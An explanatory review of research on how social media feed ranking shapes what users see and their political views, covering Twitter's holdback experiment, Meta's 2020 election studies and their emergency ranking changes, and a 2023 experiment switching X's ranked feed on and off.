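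Removing the 30 accounts from the calculation wouldn't solve the problem, because the user might have found some of them anyway, through a friend's repost, and might have followed other accounts that never appeared in the ranked feed. The present list depends on the order in which the user came across accounts, and researchers can't rerun that order. This effect, called path dependence, can develop quickly. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found that the accounts people followed changed within a seven-week experiment.

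People who switch to a chronological feed also bring habits from the ranked one. If they are used to finding the most interesting posts at the top, they may close the app after a few minutes and miss most of what their friends wrote. Over some months they might learn to scroll further, unfollow accounts that post too often, or give up on the app. A short experiment therefore measures how people with ranked-feed habits use a chronological feed. A longer one gives habits time to change, but more participants drop out and the platform may change its algorithm in the meantime.

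Sharing is partly a habit too. *From likes to trusts* (Ceylan and Wood, 2026) argues that users learn from likes what to share, whether or not it is accurate. A user moved to a chronological feed would already have learned this, and so would the people whose posts appear in it.

### Early luck

Some posts succeed because a few people happened to notice them early. The Music Lab experiments, which Salganik and colleagues published in 2006, measured how much such luck can affect success. Visitors to a website could listen to songs by unknown bands and download them. Some visitors saw only the songs, while others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each one. The researchers divided the second group among eight separate "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

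The best songs seldom failed completely and the worst seldom became hits, but most could do well in one world and poorly in another. Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) note in *Good Question!* that visible popularity also turned small differences in quality into vast differences in downloads. Listing the songs in order of popularity made the results even more unequal. Wachs and colleagues also cite a later experiment on a social news site, in which a single random positive vote raised final ratings by 25%. The Reddit experiment by Chan and colleagues suggests that position alone can start such a process.

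Music Lab had eight histories to compare because visitors in one world could not influence those in another. A platform has only one history, and without ranking that history could also have gone many ways, because users would still repost what they saw. Suppose a post reached 20% of users on the real platform and, without ranking, would have reached 2%, 5% or 23% with equal probability. Ranking amplified the post by 100% relative to the average of 10%, but the figure could be +900%, +300% or −13% relative to the individual outcomes. Even a perfect model of the platform could therefore give only a range of amplification figures for a single post.

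Much of this luck cancels out in an average over thousands of posts, provided that they succeed or fail independently. Posts by the same author aren't independent if one early success brings the author followers who then see everything the author writes.

### Users who choose what they watch

Audits of YouTube with automated accounts found that following its recommendations led to increasingly partisan or conspiratorial videos. But studies of real people's browsing found that recommendations were not the main route to such videos, which viewers often reached from other websites. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) uses a simulation to show that both findings can be true of the same system.

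The simulation has 600 users, arranged from left to right by their politics, and 600 items on five topics: 75 Far Left, 125 Left, 200 Center, 125 Right and 75 Far Right. Each item has a utility for each user, a number representing how much the user values it. Center items have some value for many people, while Far Left and Far Right items have value mainly for a few. The recommender doesn't use the topics or the utilities. It finds the ten users whose histories most resemble a given user's, scores items by how many of those ten chose them, and offers 20 that the user hasn't consumed.

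The system first builds histories from users who each interact with it about 60 times and choose items in proportion to their utility. The researchers then replace one user's history with a single item and record what follows.

In one version, the user picks at random from the recommendations, as a simple automated account would. Wherever these users started, the system showed them more and more Far Left and Far Right items. For those who started with one Far Right item, Far Right items rose from about 13% of recommendations, close to their share of the catalogue, to about 17% after 20 steps. This is probably because each random pick of a niche item makes the user's history look more like those of the item's few devoted fans, and the system then recommends other items those fans chose.

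In the other version, the user chooses by utility. Most users pass over the extreme items, so their histories don't resemble the fans', and the system has little basis for recommending more such items to them. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compared these choices with what the same users would choose from the whole catalogue, again in proportion to utility. If a topic would make up 25% of a user's choices from the catalogue but makes up 50% with the recommender, they count it as amplified. On average, the recommender reduced consumption of Far Left and Far Right items.

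That baseline differs from a chronological feed because no real user can compare every item in a catalogue. The measure also counts what users chose, whereas amplification usually refers to what a system showed them. The simulation keeps users' tastes fixed, so it cannot show whether recommendations gradually make people more extreme.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tried only one set of parameters, and they compare their result to an "existence proof". It shows that a simple system can produce both findings, but YouTube may work differently. They also stress that the result concerns niche content of any kind, so videos about Japanese carpentry could follow the same pattern. Still, the simulation gives a good reason to doubt audits in which automated accounts click on whatever comes next. "Counterfactual bots", which start by replaying a real person's viewing history, are one attempt to make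 such audits more realistic.

### A model in which everyone's feed changes

Some users' choices can also change what everyone else sees. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) models a whole platform that ranks news by popularity, so its results bear on the system-wide question. Users in the model want to know the true value of something, such as the net benefit of a vaccine, represented as a point on a line. Their initial opinions and the values reported by news items are both scattered around the truth in a bell curve.

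Users arrive one at a time. Before clicking, they can tell only which side an item is on. Most prefer items on their own side, and all are more likely to click on items near the top. If the value of an item they read is close to their own opinion, they may "highlight" it, which stands for liking or sharing. A click adds 1 to the item's popularity, and a highlight adds another η (eta), a weight that the platform chooses. The next user sees the items in order of popularity.

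People with more extreme opinions highlight more often. In the simplest version of the model, the probability that a user is willing to highlight anything is

p = 1 − e^(−z²/2)

where z is the distance of the user's opinion from the midpoint, in standard deviations. This probability is zero at the midpoint, 39% at one standard deviation and 86% at two. The clicks that an item attracts are then roughly proportional to 1 + η × h, where h is how often its readers highlight it. If readers highlight a moderate item 5% of the time and a more extreme one 20% of the time, the two get equal traffic when η is 0. When η is 10, the extreme item gets twice as much (3 against 1.5), and when η is 100, it gets 3.5 times as much (21 against 6).

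In simulations, raising the weight η from 0 to 100 increased the average distance between the truth and the items people clicked on from 2.4 to 3.6. Germano and colleagues call this effect "crowding out the truth". The gap between what the two sides read grew from 1.8 to 2.8. Total engagement also rose, so a platform that wants engagement has a reason to choose a high weight even if it has no interest in promoting extreme views.

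The result reverses if people of all opinions highlight equally often. Most opinions lie near the truth, so most highlights then go to items near the truth, and a higher η reduces both misinformation and polarization. Germano and colleagues think this version may fit sport and entertainment. For politics, they cite data on ten million American Facebook users, in which people with strong political leanings shared a disproportionate amount of the political news but not of the lighter news.

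The model also places the truth in the middle of public opinion, so extreme items are inaccurate by definition. Small departures from this assumption don't affect the result, but Germano and colleagues acknowledge that large ones may. If most people were wrong about something, promoting a minority's view could bring readers closer to the truth. The proofs also rely on the simplification that an item's average rank improves linearly with its expected popularity, which held in the researchers' simulations.

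To test the model, they used surveys from before and after Facebook adopted its "meaningful social interactions" formula in 2018. In Italy and the United States, people who got political information online, and from Facebook in particular, became more likely to report extreme positions than people who did not. Their affective polarization, the gap between how they felt about their own political side and the other, also grew more. Facebook changed the ranking for all its users at once, so this comparison can pick up system-wide effects that an experiment on a few users would miss. But people choose whether to use Facebook, so its users may have differed from other people in ways that affected their polarization during those years.

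### What authors learn to post

The news items in this model never change, however popular they become. But real authors see which of their posts do well and can write more like them. An experiment that reorders existing posts also holds the content constant, so it can't show how the platform influenced that content, as Tech Policy Press notes in *Algorithms shift polarization why does policy still miss the real problem*.

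Wachs and colleagues measured how upvotes affect whether people keep posting on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. In 2022 they gave zero, one or two anonymous upvotes to new questions from 22,856 users. Within four weeks, 28.8% of the users who received an upvote had asked another question, compared with 27.1% of those who received none, and 18.4% had answered someone else's question, compared with 16.3%. A second upvote had no additional effect.

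An upvote on a Stack Overflow question pleases its author and raises the question's rank, so more people see it and someone is more likely to answer. Wachs and colleagues estimated how much each effect contributed to the author's later activity. The upvote itself explained most of the increase in asking questions, which faded within twelve weeks. Greater visibility explained a substantial part of the increase in answering them, which lasted, apparently because people who had received help became more willing to give it. Ranking can therefore affect how much people contribute. The experiment did not test whether ranking affects what they write, but Wachs and colleagues cite a study of Reddit in which users who received awards later posted content more like their awarded posts.

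*Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) extends this reasoning to a whole platform. Ranking by engagement rewards some messages, people who post learn which messages spread, and the supply gradually changes for everyone. Clementson calls this a "selection environment", by analogy with natural selection. This process could explain why experiments on ranked feeds have found small or inconsistent effects on political opinions, even if ranking does serious damage over time. Both groups in such an experiment read posts by people who have already adapted to ranking, so comparing the groups does not measure the effect of that adaptation.

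The argument is plausible, but it could be used to explain away any failure to find an effect, so it needs predictions that could turn out false. The most direct test would record what authors publish, rather than what users see, before and after a platform changes its weights. If Clementson is right, posts of the favoured kind should become more common after a delay, once authors have noticed the results, and less common again if the platform reverses the change. Facebook raised the weight of reshares in 2018 and cut it in 2020, which would suit such a study if researchers had a large sample of posts from those years. They would also need a comparison with platforms that made no change, because an election or a pandemic can alter what people write about on every platform.

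The same data could show how the supply changes. Existing authors may change their style, or they may keep writing as before while the less successful ones quit and others replace them. If ranking causes the change, authors who depend on it for their audience should change more than those who reach most of their readers by email. If both groups changed equally, the news or the public mood would be a more likely cause.

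Randomly rewarding some authors for a certain kind of post would give stronger evidence that ranking was the cause. But authors imitate one another, and if those in the control group copied the posts they saw succeeding, the experiment would understate the effect. Reposts by users with ranked feeds cause a similar understatement by raising a post's reach in the chronological group.

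## Experiments run by the platforms themselves

When Twitter began ranking its feed in 2016, it left a randomly chosen 1% of its users on the chronological feed. Companies withhold a feature from a group like this, called a holdback group, to measure the feature's effect on everyone else. Four years later, Huszár and colleagues used this group to measure how ranking changed the reach of politicians and news outlets.

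### Twitter's holdback group

Twitter assigned accounts at random, either when the experiment began or when a new user signed up, and the assignment lasted as long as the account did. A further 4% of accounts had the ranked feed and served as the comparison. These users could set the phone app to show the latest tweets first, but it went back to ranking after a period of inactivity. Huszár and colleagues still counted users who did this as ranked users, which keeps the two groups comparable but slightly understates the effect of ranking. Nearly two million accounts with chronological feeds were active each day. The ranked feed also contained some tweets from accounts the user didn't follow, often because a followed account had liked them, so the results combine the effects of adding posts and reordering them.

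The researchers looked for countries with at least 100,000 accounts in the holdback group and a reliable list of national legislators. The seven that qualified were the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany. Turkey had enough users, but the researchers could identify accounts for only 110 of its 600 members of parliament. In total they found 3,634 legislators' accounts. They counted views from each legislator's own country between 1 April and 15 August 2020, and left out plain retweets because several legislators may retweet the same post.

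Every party reached more people through ranked feeds than through chronological ones, in some cases three times as many. The researchers then compared the largest mainstream left-wing party in each country with its right-wing counterpart. In Canada, ranking raised the Liberals' reach by 43% and the Conservatives' by 167%. In the United Kingdom, it raised Labour's by 112% and the Conservatives' by 176%. Ranking raised the right-wing party's reach more in six of the seven countries, by a statistically significant margin. In Germany, the gains of the Social Democrats and the Christian Democrats did not differ significantly.

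Prime ministers and cabinet members sit in parliament in Canada and the United Kingdom, but a few famous accounts didn't explain the gap, which remained when the researchers removed leading figures of both government and opposition. Being in power didn't explain it either, since the British Conservatives were governing and the Canadian Conservatives were not.

In countries where far-left or far-right parties held a substantial number of seats, such as Germany with Die Linke and the AfD, ranking generally amplified those parties less than moderate ones. Many people had expected ranking to favour the extremes. The finding covers only elected politicians, so extreme groups outside parliament may have fared differently.

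The gap between left and right disappeared when the researchers looked at politicians one at a time. Ranking raised some politicians' reach by up to 400% and reduced that of others, and party membership did not predict who gained. The party and individual figures can differ because politicians from the same party have overlapping audiences. The individual comparison can also miss a moderate difference between parties, because individual gains vary so widely that such a difference is hard to distinguish from chance.

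### News outlets under two sets of ratings

Huszár and colleagues also analysed about 100 million tweets that linked to political news, whoever had posted them, and counted views in the United States. Under AllSides' ratings, ranking amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones. Left-leaning outlets gained 12% and right-leaning outlets marginally more. Under Ad Fontes Media's ratings, the most left-wing outlets gained only 10.5%, noticeably less than the other categories. Those categories gained similar amounts, although neutral outlets gained less than partisan ones.

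Ad Fontes places some left-wing outlets, such as Vox and CNN's opinion pages, one step closer to the centre than AllSides does. Ranking also affected outlets within a category quite differently. In AllSides' left-wing category, it increased Vox's reach by 16% and reduced BuzzFeed's by 2%. A category's figure can therefore change when a few large outlets move into or out of it.

The gains for news were much smaller than those for legislators, perhaps partly because ratios have less room to rise for content that many users already see. If 80% of users with chronological feeds already saw a link from some category each day, that category's amplification ratio could not exceed 25%.

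### Why the right gained more

Huszár and colleagues suggested that parties might use Twitter in different ways, but they did not test this. When Twitter announced the results in 2021, it said the study had identified what was happening, and that explaining why would be much harder.

The researchers also described two limits of the experiment. First, interference through retweets probably made the measured effects too small. Second, Twitter had used the experiment to tune its ranking. Twitter did not train its models on the holdback group's data, but engineers regularly tested the models' predictions on that group and used the results when deciding which features to release. The ranked feed was therefore a succession of algorithms, each chosen partly on evidence from this comparison, and the published figures apply to the versions that ran in mid-2020.

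Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) examined ranked and chronological feeds that another team had collected from 806 American users in February 2023. Most of these users leaned left, so the researchers matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones. Right-leaning accounts again gained from ranking and left-leaning accounts lost. Musk's account gained the most, appearing in the chronological feeds of 94 of the 376 participants and in the ranked feeds of 179.

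Efstratiou and colleagues also found that accounts gained more if Musk had replied to them or retweeted them, and if a larger share of their tweets stirred up conflict. Both were more common on the right. A language model classed 30% of the average right-leaning account's tweets as agitating, compared with 22% on the left and 12% for neutral accounts. Musk had interacted with 99 right-leaning accounts in the sample, about twice as many as expected if politics had played no part. After the researchers adjusted for these and other differences, right-leaning accounts gained no more than neutral ones.

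Left-leaning accounts still did worse than neutral ones, so the analysis leaves part of the gap between left and right unexplained. It also shows only correlations. Musk may have replied to accounts because they were already becoming prominent in ranked feeds, including his own. His attention also can't explain the results from 2020, when he didn't own the company. Agitating posts could explain those results if right-wing politicians in six countries posted more of them, but nobody has checked this against the 2020 data.

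Businesses and government officials with the older type of verification lost exposure compared with unverified accounts. This seems to conflict with the earlier study, in which every party gained from ranking in 2020. Efstratiou and colleagues say the different dates, countries and definitions of a government account may explain the conflict. Their sample contained only 65 government accounts, so it is weak evidence of a reversal.

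### The chronological feed experiment at Meta

Twitter's experiment measured what people saw but not their political views. In 2020 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began a project with outside academics to study both what people saw and their political views during the American presidential election. Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic team, which included 15 other researchers.

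In one experiment, led by Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan, Meta recruited Facebook and Instagram users through an invitation at the top of their feeds. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Meta replaced the ranked feeds of a randomly chosen group of participants with chronological ones. Participants completed up to five surveys before and after the US presidential election.

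*First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that switching to a chronological feed greatly changed what people saw on Facebook. Political content made up 13.5% of feeds on average before the switch and rose by 15.2%. Content from untrustworthy sources made up 2.6% and rose by 68.8%, while uncivil content made up 3.2% and fell by 43%. The table below uses the chronological feed as the baseline instead.

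| Content on Facebook | Share of chronological feed | Share of ranked feed | Amplification ratio | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 15.6% | 13.5% | −13% | −2.1 points |
| From untrustworthy sources | 4.4% | 2.6% | −41% | −1.8 points |
| Uncivil | 1.8% | 3.2% | +75% | +1.4 points |

Compared with a chronological feed, Facebook's ranking thus reduced the share of untrustworthy content but amplified incivility. The changes on Instagram were smaller. The chronological feed there raised political content by 4.8% and untrustworthy content by 22.1%, and it did not reduce incivility.

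People with chronological feeds also used the platforms less. Volunteers with ranked feeds spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average monthly user in the US, while those with chronological feeds spent 37% more. Chronological feeds therefore cut their time by about a fifth (1.37 ÷ 1.73 = 0.79). If the number of posts they saw fell by the same proportion, they saw about a third more untrustworthy posts but 9% fewer political ones, even though both made up a larger share of the feed. Some of that time went to competitors. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that people moved to chronological feeds spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube.

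Despite these changes, the surveys showed no significant effect on affective polarization, disagreement over political issues, political knowledge or turnout. Guess and colleagues offered several possible reasons. Three months may have been too short, and other countries may differ from the United States. The volunteers' friends still had ranked feeds, which influenced what those friends shared. A later experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues changed political attitudes only when ranking was switched on. They suggest another reason, which is that people keep following the accounts they found through ranking after it is switched off.

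### Reshares, like-minded sources and leaving altogether

Another team in the project removed all reshared posts from volunteers' Facebook feeds for three months. This cut the political news they saw by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. It also left them knowing less about the news, because reshares had brought them more reliable reporting than unreliable reporting. Polarization did not change significantly.

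Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, ranked posts lower if they came from friends, groups or pages that shared the user's political leaning. Among 23,377 users, the share of like-minded content was 53.7% in the control group and 36.2% in the treated group. The share from sources with the opposite leaning was 20.7% in the control group and 27.9% in the treated group, which accounts for less than half of the difference. Content from sources with no clear leaning accounts for the rest. Treated users were more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw.

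Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content and found no measurable change in any of the eight main political attitudes. They could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. For ethical reasons they never increased like-minded content, so the experiment doesn't show whether seeing more of it would polarize people.

Two other papers from the project report similar results. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* describes an experiment in which a cut of about 70% in exposure to sources that repeatedly published misinformation had no measurable effects on attitudes. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports no detectable effects from six weeks without political advertisements.

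In the most drastic experiment, researchers paid people to stay off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the election. According to Iyer, it began with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Leaving reduced affective polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations on each platform, which was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. If giving up Facebook for six weeks hardly changes how people feel about the other party, reordering its posts for a few months is unlikely to change those feelings much either. But all of these experiments took place during one bitterly contested election, when many people had already made up their minds.

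### Meta's emergency changes

Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary changes to Facebook's ranking, known as "break-glass" measures, which were meant to make false claims of voter fraud less visible. They affected the ranked feed that served as the control condition in the chronological feed experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Guess and colleagues had not reported the changes. Readers might therefore conclude that Facebook's ordinary ranking curbs misinformation, when the experiment had tested an emergency version.

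To estimate how much the emergency changes mattered, Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset from Meta on views of links to more than a thousand news sources. From 3 November 2020 to early March 2021, untrustworthy outlets' share of news views was about 24% lower than in the rest of the year they examined. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues concluded that the emergency changes could account for a considerable part of this difference.

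By a rough calculation, if the emergency changes had lowered the ranked feed's untrustworthy share by 24% throughout the experiment, the share would have been 3.4% without them instead of 2.6%. That is still 22% below the chronological feed's 4.4%, so ordinary ranking would account for about half of the published reduction.

The real correction could be larger or smaller. Bagchi and colleagues judged news outlets by an independent organization's ratings, while Guess and colleagues counted posts from any user with at least two reports of misinformation. The periods overlap only partly, and the dates when most of the 63 changes took effect aren't public. Another study from the project suggests that some of the changes worked before election day. According to Iyer, it found that views of the most widely shared misinformation fell almost to zero in the two weeks before the vote, as Meta was introducing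 the measures. The emergency changes may also have reduced what users with ranked feeds reshared into other people's chronological feeds, which would hide some of the changes' effect.

Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. After the critique appeared, Meta said it had been open with the researchers about its actions during the study, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. The company and its academic partners also said Meta had no control over the paper's conclusions. An editor at *Science*, which published the paper, said no correction was needed, but that the journal cared how people would cite it with another election approaching.

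These replies concern the researchers' independence and the accuracy of what they reported, but the ranked feed in the experiment was still partly an emergency one. The critique weakens the claim that Facebook's ranking usually protects people from untrustworthy sources more than it weakens the results on attitudes. Cutting exposure to such sources by 70% had no measurable effect on attitudes either, so a somewhat larger gap between the two feeds would probably not have produced one within three months.

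### Research by permission

Outsiders could not have run Twitter's experiment, because they can't keep a random sample of users off ranked feeds for four years or record every tweet that stays on a user's screen for half a second. Twitter also didn't have to find volunteers, because its legal and privacy teams decided that the sample, which existed to help the company improve its product, required no extra consent. The sample was therefore not biased towards people who like taking part in research.

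Meta's project recruited volunteers, and according to Iyer only 1.3% of the people who saw the invitation consented. The volunteers used Facebook far more than most people, and the researchers had to weight the survey results to make them representative. But surveying volunteers let the researchers connect what people saw with what they believed, which was not possible with Twitter's records. For other questions, they could use aggregated data on every active adult user in the United States.

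Both companies had a say in the research. All but one of the Twitter study's authors had worked for the company, and the other was a paid consultant. Twitter's public policy, investor relations, intellectual property and communications teams had to approve the paper before it could be submitted. The authors said that none of these teams asked for changes, and that earlier comments from colleagues had improved the work. The policy team had objected to studying only the United States and the United Kingdom, and other teams had questioned the reliance on AllSides alone. Still, Twitter could have refused publication. It offered other researchers daily totals on request, which let them recalculate the main figures but not change what counts as a view or study other kinds of tweets.

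Meta gave outside academics more formal protection. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), the company said the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence". They took no money from Meta, registered their analyses in advance and had the final say over the text. Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism who observed the project for three years, judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy. But he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not recommend it as a model.

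Wagner gave his reasons in an interview with Hendrix, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (2023). Meta paid for the research, and the academics never held the raw data on individual users. The company could reject a proposal on legal or privacy grounds, and it would not let them invent new kinds of feed, so they could test only changes it was willing to build. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer what they knew. One team asked for data on who was connected to whom and was refused. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that network data would have been possible. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding. Columbia Journalism Review reported that, according to Wagner and several researchers, Meta had supplied virtually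 all the data they requested.

The order of publication also worked in Meta's favour. Its researchers recommended finishing the feed experiments first, having told Wagner that those papers were the least likely to show large effects. An innocent explanation was that experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in leading journals. But the first headlines, in July 2023, were largely about how Facebook was not to blame for polarization. Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, said the studies added to evidence that the platforms' key features alone do not cause harmful polarization. *Science* objected to his interpretation. Wagner agreed with the journal and added that no serious researcher had claimed social media was the only cause.

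By then the data were almost three years old. The researchers had planned to publish in the summer of 2021, but the analysis took longer than expected and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021 extended the project. Munger argues in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?* that such experiments produce precise numbers whose relevance elsewhere is unclear, because platforms change too quickly for anyone to repeat the experiments. The emergency changes are an example, since they altered the ranked feed during the experiment.

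Delay and change would also cause problems for independent researchers, but they are harder to deal with when only the company knows what it changed. Bagchi and colleagues note that the academics had to register their plans in advance, while Meta did not have to register changes to its algorithm. A company that knows it is being studied could even improve its ranking while the study runs. There is no evidence that Meta did this in 2020, when fear of unrest gave it another obvious reason to change its ranking. Bagchi and colleagues want platforms to disclose major changes and give independent researchers regular access to data. Their own check was possible only because Meta had shared a second dataset, which Facebook had not updated for two years when they published their findings in 2024.

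## Independent experiments that change real users' feeds

X lets users choose between a ranked feed (the "For you" tab) and a chronological one (the "Following" tab), so researchers can test its ranking without the company's help by paying people to use one tab or the other. Gauthier and colleagues did this with 4,965 active users in the United States in the summer of 2023. Other researchers have written browser extensions that reorder or hide posts before the user sees them, which makes it possible to test even feeds that no platform offers.

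### Switching X's ranking on and off

The participants were members of polling company YouGov's survey panel who said they used X at least several times a month. During a first survey in July, YouGov's software randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds. They earned $2.50 for staying on that feed and answering a second survey about seven weeks later.

Before the experiment, 76% of participants had used X's default ranked feed and 24% had used the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues analysed these groups as separate experiments. Among the former chronological users, 580 switched to the ranked feed and 626 didn't, so comparing them shows the effect of turning ranking on. Among the former ranked users, 1,841 switched to the chronological feed and 1,918 didn't, which shows the effect of turning ranking off. Meta's chronological feed experiment in 2020 had tested only the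 effect of turning ranking off.

Some participants also installed a Chrome extension that saved the first 100 posts from both of their feeds. A language model, Llama 3, labelled each post by political leaning and by the type of account that posted it. The table uses the chronological feed as the baseline. The first three rows group posts by account type and the last two by leaning, so the categories overlap.

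| Posts on X | Share of chronological feed | Amplification ratio | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| From news outlets | 26.7% | −58% | −15.5 points |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | +21% | +9.1 points |
| From political activists | 21.5% | +27% | +5.9 points |
| Conservative | 14.6% | +20% | +2.9 points |
| Liberal | 32.0% | +3% | +1.0 point |

The largest change was the loss of news. Ranking favoured conservative posts over liberal ones, but liberal posts were still about twice as common in both feeds, probably because the sample had more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. Because conservative posts started from a low share, the contrast looks larger in ratios than in absolute increases.

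Ranking raised the share of posts from conservative activists by 2.8 percentage points and the share from liberal activists by 3.1 points. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), a summary from the University of St. Gallen, the university of one of the researchers, mentions only right-wing activists.

### What happened to people's opinions

The second survey covered participants' policy priorities and their views on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. The first row of the next table gives the average share of a participant's top priorities that were issues Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The other rows give the percentage of participants who held each view.

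| | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Unfavourable view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Turning on the ranked feed moved opinion in a conservative direction on all three questions, by 4.7, 5.5 and 7.4 points. The sizes of these effects are uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for the question on the Trump investigations runs from 0.8 to 10.2 points. Testing many questions also makes it more likely that some will show an effect by chance, so Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. It rose by 0.12 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21.

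Switching ranking off had no significant effect on any of these opinions. The index moved less than 0.02 standard deviations in the conservative direction. A shortage of data can't explain this, because this part of the experiment had three times as many participants as the other.

The ranked feed may have made some people more sceptical of the case against Trump, but neither switch affected which party people identified with or their affective polarization (hostility between Democrats and Republicans).

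The changes in opinion appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to compare the parties reliably. Yet ranking raised the conservative share of political posts less for Republicans and independents (from 52.4% to 54.2%) than for Democrats (from 5.4% to 9.3%). Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people who already lean towards a message are easier to persuade. If so, how much a feed amplifies conservative posts would be a poor guide to whose opinions it will change.

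### The explanation from follow lists

Ranking a feed can change people's opinions, but removing the ranking does not change them back. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts people start following while they use the ranked feed. It shows them posts from accounts they don't follow, including conservative activists, and they follow some of these accounts. The activists' posts then appear in their chronological feeds too, so someone who leaves the ranked feed after years of use is still partly influenced by it.

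Evidence for the first steps comes from lists of the accounts that participants followed, which the researchers collected from those who shared their account names. Users who had switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one were 3.7 points more likely to follow conservative accounts than those who had stayed on the chronological feed. Conservative activists also made up a larger share of the accounts they followed, by 0.18 standard deviations. Liberal activists showed no such gain, although the ranked feed had promoted them too. People who switched ranking off did not significantly change the types of account they followed.

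The extension saved both tabs, including the one a participant had been told not to use, so the researchers could see what the chronological tab would have shown people who used the ranked one. After seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to ranking than for those who had not, an increase of 60%. Posts from conservative activists were up by 28%. The two groups' feeds had not differed in this way before the experiment.

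The 60% figure is rough because the interval around the 9-point estimate runs from 2.6 to 15.5 points. Only 599 participants ran the extension at the end. If a quarter of them had started on the chronological feed, as in the full sample, the comparison involved about 150 people.

The last step, from the new follows to lasting opinions, is an inference. People who switched ranking on were still using the ranked feed when they answered the second survey, so its posts could have influenced them directly, even if they followed no one new. No one in the experiment switched ranking on and then off again, so a press release, Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026), goes too far in describing the effects as shown to persist after users return to a chronological feed. Testing that would require a third stage, in which the 580 people who had switched to the ranked feed went back. Even if their opinions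 stayed the same, the reason might be that people don't readily abandon an opinion, rather than that they still followed the new accounts. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask a random half of the group to unfollow the accounts they had added.

The explanation does fit some other results. Gauthier and colleagues point out that quitting a platform, unlike switching its ranking off, also cuts people off from the accounts they follow. In a 2018 experiment, leaving Facebook reduced political polarization. In the 2020 experiment with Meta, it reduced reported votes for Trump relative to his opponent, but the reduction fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

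### Other explanations for the asymmetry

Ranking could be switched on only for the 24% who had chosen the chronological feed over the default. They were slightly older than the others, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for serious news. Ranking may affect such people more, and switching it on for the first time may have done little to the other 76%. Gauthier and colleagues tested this by reweighting each group to match the other on the characteristics they had measured, and the asymmetry remained. They also found that participants who merely resembled chronological users did not respond the way chronological users did.

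These checks can't cover traits that nobody measured. Gauthier and colleagues give the example of a desire for control, which might lead people both to reject the default ranked feed and to react differently to what it shows them. Because the ranked feed is the default, many of these users had probably tried it before. For them, the experiment measures the effect of returning to it, which may differ from the effect of a first encounter.

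Compliance is a smaller worry. For most participants, the researchers had to rely on self-reports, and about 85% said they had stayed on the assigned feed always or most of the time. Among those who ran the extension, which recorded the setting, the figure was 89%, though people willing to install it may also have been more conscientious. Noncompliance would normally make both effects look smaller. It could produce the asymmetry only if people told to give up ranking had complied far less than the rest. But those who gave up ranking and ran the extension saw many more posts from news outlets in their assigned feeds, so the switch did change what at least these participants saw.

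About a fifth of participants didn't return for the second survey, and dropout was slightly higher among those who had to change feeds (22.7%) than among those who didn't (20.9%). Gauthier and colleagues calculated how much selective dropout could have biased the estimates and concluded that it did not account for the results. Participants knew which feed they were using, but they were not told what the researchers expected to find.

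### Reactions from other researchers

Graham, a communication researcher at Queensland University of Technology, called the experiment a rare randomized study of a major platform under real conditions. Four Spanish and Italian academics also judged it rigorous in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), but they agreed less about what it means.

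Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, thinks X's algorithm promotes whatever attracts engagement, which in the United States in 2023 happened to be conservative content. Elsewhere the same system might favour the left. Posts in the ranked feed had almost five times as many likes, on average, as posts in the chronological feed. But this is weak evidence that engagement is the cause, because a post that X shows to more people will also collect more likes. A better test would compare liberal and conservative posts that had attracted equal engagement before X began to recommend them.

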